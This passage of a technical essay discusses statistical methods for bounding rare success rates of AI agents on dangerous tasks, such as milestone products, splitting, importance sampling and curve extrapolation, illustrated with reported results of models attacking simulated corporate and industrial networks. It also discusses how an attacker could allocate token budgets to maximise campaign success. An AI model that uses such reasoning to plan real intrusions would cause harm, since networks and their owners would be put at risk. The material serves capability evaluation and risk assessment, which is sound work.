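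The limit with uniform priors is more than 200 times lower than the limit from forty whole-task failures. That improvement comes from assuming that the agent has to pass all four milestones and that the prepared states are realistic. Even so, if p were 1 in 2,700, 10,000 whole-task attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

The choice of prior also matters more than for a single task. With uniform priors, the average estimate after ten failures is 1 in 12 per milestone, or about 1 in 21,000 for the task. With the Beta(0.05, 1) prior, which has much more weight near zero, it is 1 in 221 per milestone and 1 in 2.4 billion for the task. The estimates differ by a factor of 18 at each milestone, and multiplying the four milestones' estimates raises that factor to the fourth power.

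### The same idea in reliability engineering

Engineers have long used products of this kind to estimate the chance of rare accidents. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) trace splitting to 1951 work by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on particle transmission. In multilevel splitting, the analyst runs many random simulations and selects those that reach a first level on the way to the rare event. Each of these becomes the starting point for several new simulations, which continue independently towards the next level. The product of the fractions that pass each level estimates the probability of the event.

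Subset simulation uses the same product. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often random earthquakes would bend a building past its safe limit. The engineer simulates 1,000 earthquakes, keeps the 100 that bend the building most, and sets the first level at the amount of bending that separates them from the rest. Small random changes to those 100 then produce 900 more earthquakes that also pass the first level. The engineer keeps the worst tenth of the resulting 1,000 and repeats the process. Six levels, each with a conditional probability of one tenth, reach an event with a probability of 10^-6. By Beck and Zuev's formulas, this takes about 5,500 simulations and has a standard error of about half the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 4 million for the same precision. *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) shows that under an ideal version of the method, the number of samples needed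 to reach the event once averages ln(1/p). That is about 14 for a one-in-a-million event, compared with a million for ordinary sampling.

The milestone method differs from splitting in where the later runs start. Splitting continues simulations that have already reached a level, so the starting states occur about as often as they would naturally. Phuong and colleagues instead started the agent from a solution written by a person. When Højmark and colleagues tested the method, they started each run from a randomly chosen earlier run that had passed the previous milestone. This is closer to splitting, but it is possible only if the agent has passed that milestone at least once.

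Both engineering methods need some measure of how close a simulation came to the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive version for language models, in which each level depends on the scores of the current samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce an extremely long response. The estimates used as few as 200 evaluations.

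Length is a convenient score because every response has one, even a response far below the limit, whereas a failed search for a software flaw may give no sign of how close it came to succeeding. Eshra and colleagues also had to define the set of possible prompts, which they did by converting random numbers into sequences of tokens. They warn that their probabilities apply to those artificial prompts and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

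### When an expert chooses the next action

If an agent fails every attempt at a milestone, the method gives a limit on the success rate for that step but doesn't measure it. Phuong and colleagues proposed a fallback called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the model generates N possible actions. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gave them, and an expert picks the first that seems likely to make progress. The agent then continues from that action.

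The method counts a choice of the i-th action as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help. That is 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. Every bit halves the estimated success probability, so the i-th action multiplies it by

1/(i(i + 1)),

which is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over positions in the list. But they don't measure how often the model would have made a useful choice by itself.

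Højmark and colleagues compare this with importance sampling, another standard way to estimate rare events. The analyst samples outcomes from a substitute distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change. If an outcome x has probability P(x) under the original distribution and Q(x) under the substitute, each occurrence of the event gets the weight P(x)/Q(x). The estimate is the average weight over all samples, with zero for samples in which the event doesn't occur. It is correct on average as long as the substitute can produce every version of the event that the original can.

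Suppose the model has probability s of choosing a useful action, and the expert picks a useful one at random, in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Each useful action is then 1/s times as likely as it was without help, so the correct weight is s. If every action is useful, the expert adds nothing and the weight is 1, but expert best-of-N still gives the step a factor of 1/2.

In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on through eight milestones. It succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs, but the estimate from expert best-of-N was 0.4%, or one half to the eighth power. Højmark and colleagues argue that no way of converting bits into probabilities could fix this, because an evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, until it needed as many bits of help as a hard task. The two tasks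 would still have very different success rates.

The formula also makes the estimate depend heavily on luck. Suppose that 1 action in 10 is useful and that the order of the list is unrelated to usefulness. The first useful action typically appears around position 7, which gives a factor of 1/56 instead of 1/10. If the expert could examine lists of any length, the average factor over many repetitions would be about 1/12, because a useful action sometimes comes first and gives a factor of 1/2. But Højmark and colleagues ran the method only three times per task, and few evaluators could run it many more times, because an expert has to read every list.

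Researchers can use proper weights if a second language model, instead of an expert, makes the event more common. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal parameters to make a chosen event more likely. They can calculate each output's probability under both models, and its exact weight is the original probability divided by the altered one. If the altered model produces the event 1 time in 100, and each such output is 10 million times less likely under the original, the estimate is 10^-2 × 10^-7, or 10^-9.

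Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as low as 10^-9. For one group of events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training of the altered model. On the small model GPT-2, estimates for events with probabilities below 10^-7 used 128 samples each, and 95% of them were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

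The main danger is that the altered model may learn only some of the ways the event can happen. If it finds one of two equally likely routes and almost never takes the other, most estimates will be half the true value, and a rare sample from the other route will get a very large weight. Yang and colleagues counter this by monitoring how uneven the weights are during training. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a signal that can guide training towards the event. They have tested it with a fixed prompt on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, but not on tasks that take an agent days.

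### Routes that skip the milestones

Højmark and colleagues checked both of Phuong's methods on ten tasks where success was common enough to measure directly. Most had two to eight milestones and involved GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 running Python code, working in a terminal or solving maths and logic problems. The researchers chose tasks in which each step depended on the previous one, which should suit the milestone method. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone.

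They scored the complete runs in two ways. Under the first, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. Nine of the ten success rates fell within the milestone method's 97.5% interval. The exception was a task in which the agent had to modify a program twice. The milestone estimate for that task was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, but 1 of the 100 complete runs succeeded. A true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time, so the miss may have been due to chance.

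Under the second scoring rule, only the final answer counted. Seven of the ten success rates were then above the interval's upper limit, and all ten were above the milestone estimate. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Success rate, final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles hidden in a series of folders | 39% | 48% | 79% | 0.4% |
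| Calculating quantities of a gas | 56% | 65% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Analysing food sales | 77% | 84% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Calculations with a Fibonacci number | 25% | 33% | 29% | 1.7% |

Two of the seven misses were by less than 2 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. The gaps in the first three rows are too large to be sampling error. Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task when only the final answer counted, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates.

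The milestone method underestimated the success rate because an agent can reach the right answer by completing the evaluator's steps in a different order, skipping one or using a method nobody anticipated. Højmark and colleagues give the examples of a crossword, where the clues have no required order, and a large program with several bugs, any of which the agent could fix first. They expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex.

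All their tasks had success rates of at least 1%, and the error from omitting a route can be much larger when p is tiny. Suppose a task has three milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 100, so the estimate for the whole task is 10^-6. If the agent also finds a shortcut past all three in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, its true success probability is about 100 times the estimate. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%, compared with 1% according to the milestone estimate. The shortcut would most likely not appear in 50 attempts at the whole task.

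### Prepared states and reached states

Starting an agent from a prepared state can cause the opposite error. A state prepared by the evaluator is usually clean, but an agent that reaches the same point on its own may have broken something, misread an earlier result or filled its memory with irrelevant text.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend comparing the product of the step rates with the success rate of complete runs. In their example, an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when tested separately, so its predicted rate of completing all four is 41%. If it completes all four in only 10% of runs, something about the complete run makes the task harder than expected from the separate tests.

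They cite two sets of results on programming tasks. In the ChainSWE benchmark, agents fix 304 bugs in 100 chains. Agents fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they worked from code containing their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when starting from correct code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) has agents keep developing a single program, whereas other benchmarks reset the program after every task. According to Peng and colleagues, agents scored about 80% or higher on its milestones when they attempted each one from a prepared version of the program. The best score when agents worked continuously was 38%.

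Both comparisons report scores for individual steps, not the chance of completing a whole chain, so neither tests the product directly. But if each step's success rate falls from 58.9% to 36.5%, the product of four such rates falls from 12% to 1.8%. An evaluator using prepared states would then overestimate p almost sevenfold.

Prepared states can make the estimate too high, and unanticipated routes can make it too low. Without knowing the size of both errors, an evaluator can't treat the product as either an upper or a lower limit on p. Comparing the product with results from complete runs is a good check when success is fairly common. But Peng and colleagues point out that when the predicted rate is close to zero, a series of failed complete runs is little evidence of whether the prediction is right. An evaluator can therefore check the method on easier tasks, but has to assume that it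 works equally well on the dangerous one.

### What a failure erases

Even with accurate step rates, the risk of a campaign depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. An intruder who alerts the defenders may have to start again from outside the network, while someone writing an attack program offline keeps every part that already works. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the risk in both cases, using an attempt budget B that counts attempts at single steps rather than at the whole task.

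Suppose that each of k steps has the same success probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can start at any of B − k + 1 points in the campaign, and each has a probability of p^k. For a long campaign in which success is still unlikely, the risk is therefore about

B p^k.

If the agent keeps all its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose their positions, so while Bp is small the risk is about

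(Bp)^k / k!.

With four steps, doubling the budget doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. Many real tasks lie in between, with checkpoints that protect some of the progress. Here are three versions of a four-step task in which each step succeeds 1 time in 100 and the campaign has 10,000 single-step attempts:

| What the agent loses when it fails | Chance of completing the task |
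|---|---|
| All progress | About 0.01% |
| Progress since the last checkpoint, with one checkpoint after step 3 | About 1% |
| Only the attempt | Practically 100% |

In the second version, the last step takes about 100 attempts on average, so an agent that reaches the checkpoint will almost certainly finish. Getting through the first three steps without a failure takes about a million attempts, so those steps determine the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that an evaluator can establish a low risk limit with the fewest tests by concentrating on such long stretches and dividing the tests equally among their steps.

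They then apply their model to the forty failures on "Implement paper" to find how many single-step attempts a campaign could have before the evaluator could no longer claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the campaign's risk is at most 1%. The answer is 185 if failure erases all progress and 10 if it erases none.

A simple calculation comes close to the first figure. The joint bound on the product is 0.006%, and a campaign of B attempts has B − 3 possible starting points for four successes in a row. Multiplying the two gives a risk below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The exact limit is 185 because attempts spent on failed runs leave fewer chances to start a new one. When the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, which don't have to be consecutive. At a success rate of 8.8% per step, the chance of getting them passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

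These limits depend heavily on how the test is designed. The figures below are for the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence, and the third column uses the simple calculation.

| Steps | Failures at each step | Largest budget if failure erases all progress | Largest budget if failure erases none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
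| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of failures at each of four steps raises the budget roughly 15-fold if a failure loses all progress, but only about doubles it if progress is kept. For a campaign of 10,000 single-step attempts and a 1% risk limit, the formulas require about 116 failures if progress is lost and about 45,000 if it is kept.

The last two rows show how an evaluator could get a reassuring result just by dividing the task into more steps. Going from three steps to six, with ten failures at each, raises the budget from 8 attempts to more than 222,000. The increase is justified only if all six steps are real obstacles. If passing one step nearly guarantees passing the next, counting them separately adds a factor to the product for a step that barely makes the task harder.

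### When one cause decides every step

All these limits assume that the agent has to pass every step in order, has no other route and loses as much progress after a failure as it does in the model. They also assume that, whatever has happened so far in the campaign, the agent's chance of passing the next step is no higher than the rate measured from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the step tests don't check it. It can still hold if the agent changes its approach, but it fails if the agent's chance rises above the measured rate, for example because it learns from error messages.

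A hidden common cause can violate this assumption even if every measured rate is correct. Suppose 2% of targets have a weakness that lets the agent pass all four steps, and the agent passes no steps on the other targets. An evaluator who tests each step on fresh, randomly chosen targets would find a 2% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives 0.02^4, or about 1 in 6 million. But the agent would complete the whole task on 2% of randomly chosen targets, because any target where it passes the first step has the weakness, so it passes the other three steps too.

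In this case, ten tests of each step on fresh targets would produce forty failures 45% of the time. The evaluator would then claim with 97.5% confidence that the risk is at most 1%, when it is 2%. As in the earlier two-step example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the limit on the success rate has to hold after every possible history, including one in which the agent has just succeeded, and not only on average.

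Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo showed in 2020 that if the failures of a system's components can depend on one another in any way, testing the components separately gives no stronger guarantee than testing the whole system. Their formula gives an upper limit of 9.2% on p when applied to the forty failures, close to the 8.8% from forty failures at the whole task. The much lower limits from milestones therefore depend entirely on restricting how the steps can be related.

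Attempts at the whole task can reveal a common cause that testing each step separately misses. In the example with the hidden weakness, 50 such attempts, each on a fresh target, would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

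## How success rates change with effort per attempt and model size

When evaluators test a whole task, they have to decide how long each attempt may run. An agent that has used 10 million tokens without finishing might have finished with 50 million. So far we have treated the success probability p as fixed, but it depends on the effort e allowed per attempt (tokens, time and tools), the elicitation set-up s and the model m, so we can write it as p(e, s, m). After 50 failures, the 95% upper bound of 5.8% applies only to the combination of e, s and m that the evaluators tested.

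A run that succeeds within 10 million tokens has also succeeded within 100 million, so p can't fall as the token limit rises, provided the agent doesn't plan around the limit. An upper bound on p from failures in long runs therefore also holds for shorter runs, but one from short runs may not hold for longer runs.

### A task that went from no successes to several

The simulated company network mentioned at the start, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls The Last Ones, is a well-documented case. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed to complete it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in April 2026. The last column below is the 95% upper bound on p for runs of up to 100 million tokens.

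| Model | Runs to 10 million tokens | Runs to 100 million tokens | Complete attacks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.7 | 10 each | None | 0 | None |
| Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.5 | 15 each | 5 each | 0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 | 0 | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 each | 10 each | 0 | 26% |
| Mythos Preview | 10 | 10 | 3 | 61% |

A model that completed the attack in 30% of runs, as Mythos Preview did, would fail five times in a row 17% of the time, so the zeros for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex don't show that either model was worse than Mythos Preview. Ten failures are stronger evidence, because a model with a 30% success rate would fail ten times in a row only 2.8% of the time. There is no bound on the success rates of GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at 100 million tokens, because AISI stopped all their runs at 10 million.

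The six models that AISI ran to 100 million tokens failed in all 40 of their attempts. If they all had the same success probability, the upper bound on it would be 7.2%. But that bound would not have applied to the next model, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports further successes soon afterward. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before. A bound measured on one version of a model may therefore be out of date for a later version with the same name.

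### No completions below 30 million tokens

No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026). So if AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, Mythos Preview would have failed all ten attempts, like the models before it.

This finding also rests on zero observed successes. AISI had by then reported 30 attempts by the two versions of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, 12 of which succeeded. If none of the 30 finished within 30 million tokens, the upper bound on the average chance of doing so is 9.5%. Even if the chance per attempt were well below that, a long series of shorter attempts could still produce a success, and a later model might need fewer tokens.

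Success rates are also likely to be very low at small budgets because the work itself takes many tokens, and an attempt that ends before the agent could have done that work will fail however skilled the model is. For each of 289 hacking and programming tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled human would take. The number of tokens rose roughly as the human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a 20-hour task would need about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which AISI says already takes millions. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this cause of rising token use from models spending more on a given task, relative to the cost of human labour.

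This changes how we calculate the risk of a campaign. Suppose an attacker has a billion tokens and a model that succeeds 30% of the time when it can use 100 million per attempt. Ten such attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the attacker instead makes 100 attempts of 10 million tokens each, and the task can't be done in 10 million, the chance is zero. More generally, a total of T tokens pays for T/e attempts, so the campaign success probability is

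1 − (1 − p(e))^(T/e),

and a capable attacker would choose the e that makes this largest. An evaluator who tests only one budget may miss that value.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs sharing the same total token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of difficult academic questions, the ten runs were better once the total reached about 219,000 tokens, and at the largest budget they raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of programming tasks, the ten runs became better only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens, and the gain was 3 percentage points. Long attacks on networks are probably more like the programming tasks, since the agent has to build on its earlier work.

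### How common is the problem?

AISI found the same problem in its narrower hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures on those tasks, and more attempts at the same limit might not have helped.

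A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $100,000. The security firm Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, recommends tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost starts high, because small budgets produce few successes, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. If no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can't calculate the cost per success.

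Raising the token limit helps more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems. Going from about 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points. On medical questions, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

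Time limits can have a similar effect. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training data for other models. Raising the limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased the average score of one agent, Kimi K3, from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time let the agent test its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty, which it couldn't do by reasoning alone.

### A better model or a larger budget

Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones depended on both the model and the budget. Here are the numbers of complete attacks for the last two Anthropic models in the table, with ten runs each:

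| Model | Within 10 million tokens | Within 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 0 | 3 |

A larger budget clearly helped Mythos Preview, since three runs that had not finished by 10 million tokens later succeeded. The evidence for a difference between the models is weaker. If both models had the same success probability and three of the 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. The newer version's six successes are much stronger evidence, since the same calculation gives 0.5%.

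The number of steps completed helps to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens therefore added about six steps, as did replacing it with Mythos Preview at the larger budget.

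An attacker with a weaker model can partly compensate by using more tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing power at inference to reach the same performance. But it finds that performance stops rising beyond some number of tokens, and that models trained with more computing power score higher at any given number of tokens. So a weaker model can't complete some tasks, however many tokens it uses.

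McFadyen and colleagues looked at whether newer models solve more tasks, solve the same tasks more reliably or use fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, were more reliable on five and used significantly fewer tokens on four. For a task with no successes so far, an increase in reach matters most, because it can raise the success rate from very small to substantial between one model and the next.

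This happened again with Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, as AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, though an error in the set-up gave it a head start. Twelve successes out of 12 give a 95% lower bound of 78% on p under those conditions. No number of failures by GPT-5.6 Sol could have ruled out this result for a later model.

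### What partial progress can predict

The average number of steps a model completes doesn't determine its chance of finishing, so extending the trend in that average across model versions isn't enough to predict when a model will finish. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps. That could mean every run stopped after step 16, which would put p near zero, or that half the runs finished and the rest failed at the first step. If each step had the same chance of success, 22% of runs would finish with this average.

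Mythos Preview's three complete runs raised its overall average to 22 steps. They account for 96 steps in total, so the seven failed runs averaged only about 18, little more than the average for Opus 4.6.

Steps also differ in how much work they take. The best run in Folkerts and colleagues' study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). They estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the last ten steps would take longer than the first 22. AISI later raised the estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

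Partial progress better indicates whether a larger budget might change the result. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly models were still completing new steps as they approached 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped progressing, while GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving. So a larger budget is less likely to have helped Sonnet 4.5 finish. The other three models' failures at 100 million tokens are a poor guide to what they could do with a billion.

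Evaluators can also extrapolate success rates from one token budget to another. On AISI's narrower tasks, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. This pattern can't hold when success rates are close to zero, because a straight line eventually goes negative as the token limit shrinks. To estimate a very small p, an evaluator needs a different curve, and the choice of curve can determine the estimate.

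### Extending a curve to longer tasks

Evaluators can also estimate p from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its narrower hacking suite, then fits a curve to a model's success rates. It reports the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, this was 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5.

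AISI uses a logistic curve. If t is the human time for a task, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, a common version is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls. Another possibility is that the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human time. This gives a constant-hazard curve,

p = 2^(−t/h).

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 19-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. Both curves can fit those results exactly, with β at about 1.22 for the logistic curve. Their predictions for other tasks are:

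| Human time | Logistic curve | Constant-hazard curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 94% | 93% |
| 2 hours | 30% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 7.3% | 0.39% |
| 20 hours | 2.5% | 0.0001% |

For tasks of up to two hours, the success rates predicted by the two curves differ by at most about 5 percentage points, so a small benchmark couldn't distinguish the curves. At 20 hours, the predicted rates differ by a factor of about 26,000. If the dangerous task in the running example takes an expert 20 hours, the logistic curve implies that a campaign of 10,000 attempts is practically certain to succeed, while the constant-hazard curve implies about a 1% chance.

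The 50 failures favor the constant-hazard curve but don't rule out the logistic curve. They have a 28% chance of happening under the logistic curve and are practically certain under the constant-hazard curve. An evaluator who initially considered the two curves equally likely would now give the logistic curve a 22% probability and estimate the campaign success probability at 23%. Nearly all of that 23% comes from the possibility that the logistic curve is correct. Testing tasks of four to eight hours would distinguish the curves better, because their predictions already differ at that length and some attempts might succeed.

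AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. AISI says its tasks aren't long enough to determine how sharply the reliability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would fall on longer ones.

A fixed token limit also makes success appear to fall too quickly with task length, because it cuts off long tasks before short ones. For the newest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is longer than the longest task in the suite, so it depends partly on the shape of the curve.

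Estimated trends across models also change with new data and with the number of tokens allowed. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate implies almost a threefold increase and the second almost a sixfold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI also found that the recent trend was about 60% steeper when it measured horizons with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

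### Sampling until the first success

When it is practical to run many attempts, an evaluator can keep going until one succeeds instead of fixing the number in advance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used this approach to study abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Small models scored zero on ordinary tests. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, they found success rates near 10^-5 that rose steadily with model size.

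Their method, PassUntil, draws answers until r of them are correct and estimates p as r/K, where K is the number of answers drawn. They set r to 1 or 2. This estimate is the value of p that makes the observed result most likely, but with so few successes it can be far off. If p is 10^-5 and r is 1, the average estimate over many repetitions is about 11.5 times the true value, because an occasional early success produces a very large estimate. With r = 2, the formula 1/(K − 1) is correct on average. Either way, the evaluator needs about r/p attempts on average, so rare successes still take many attempts to find.

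To predict a larger model's success rate, Hu and colleagues started from a known pattern in training. As a model grows, its prediction error on each token tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters, N (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the error on every token shrinks at the same rate, and eventually approaches zero, the success rate is

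p = exp(−c N^(−α)),

for positive constants c and α. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln p) = ln c − α ln N,

so the results should form a straight line when we plot ln(−ln p) against ln N.

Under this formula, a tiny success rate can quickly become substantial as model size increases. If α = 0.3 and a model has p = 10^-5, a model ten times larger has p = 0.3%, one a hundred times larger has 5.5%, and one a thousand times larger has 23%. In tests of 50 attempts, the two smallest models would probably never succeed, while the third would succeed about three times. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though p rises with each increase in size.

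Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one prediction from the average over all questions and another by fitting each question separately.

| Test | Measured success rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series of models | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
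| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The predictions are good, but the models are tiny by current standards and the target model was only 1.6 times larger than the largest one used for fitting. For questions that the small models never solved, Hu and colleagues' question-by-question method used the models' prediction error on the correct answer. An evaluator can't measure this error for a dangerous task if nobody knows a correct solution.

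The formula then failed on a set of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns from a few examples. On five, success rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with up to 100,000 attempts per question. Hu and colleagues had to leave those points off the plot because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

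Having several reasoning steps in a task does not explain the faster growth if each step follows the formula. The paper proves that combining such steps slows growth instead, because the hardest step eventually limits the model. Its preferred explanation is that a model can have several internal methods for solving a task, and one that works poorly in small models may improve faster than the others. A formula with two such methods fitted the results better, but the paper did not show that the models really work this way.

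Suppose a small model solves a task by one method with probability 10^-5 and by another with probability 10^-10, and α is 0.1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second. An evaluator testing models of about this size would see practically only the first method and, extrapolating from it, would predict a success rate of 0.07% for a model 100 times larger. The larger model would succeed 10% of the time by the second method.

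### When attempts learn from failures

Even with the same model and budget, p can rise during a campaign if attackers use what they learned from earlier attempts. If p_i is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the campaign success probability is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_B),

which is roughly 1 − exp(−(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_B)) when each p_i is small.

Suppose the first attempt has a one in a million chance of success. Without learning, 10,000 attempts have a 1% chance of producing at least one success. Now suppose each failure adds one in 100 million to the next attempt's success probability. After 10,000 failures, that probability is still only about one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one success across the 10,000 attempts is 40%. An evaluator who ran only 50 attempts would be unlikely to notice the learning, because the chance of seeing a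 success would be 0.006% with it and 0.005% without it.

Several experiments have measured how much feedback helps on easier tasks. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4 tried 15 hard programming tasks, either by writing independent solutions or by revising its code after seeing the results. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 80% of the tasks through independent solutions and 58% through revision by a single agent. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78% through independent solutions and 93% through revision. With 20,000 tokens, all three methods that used feedback reached about 98% or more. Testing only independent attempts would therefore have underestimated what the model could do with feedback, except at the smallest token budget.

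Just telling a model whether its answer is right or wrong can raise its success rate. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission raised the success rate by 9 percentage points when the models weren't told whether their answers were right, and by 25 points when they were. This feedback made no significant difference on the advanced maths problems, where models usually settled on an answer after a few tries.

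Training can make models better at learning from failure. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained programming agents on what had gone wrong in an earlier attempt. Although training used at most two attempts per task, the benefit continued in longer series of attempts. The trained agents solved 52.8% of tasks within two attempts and 70.7% within 11, while the original model solved 61.1% within 11. An evaluator who tested only first attempts would have missed most of this improvement.

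But learning doesn't necessarily keep raising the success rate. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how solution quality changed as agents' budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. At the largest budgets, extra tokens improved solutions less than the same proportional increase would have if spent on repeated independent attempts. At that point, an attacker might do better to start again, keeping only the useful findings from earlier runs.

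An evaluator can test whether a model learns from earlier attempts by letting each attempt use their results, but the whole series then counts as only one attempt. If ten series of 50 attempts each all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such series succeeds is still 26%.

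## Why doubt about the tail outweighs sampling error

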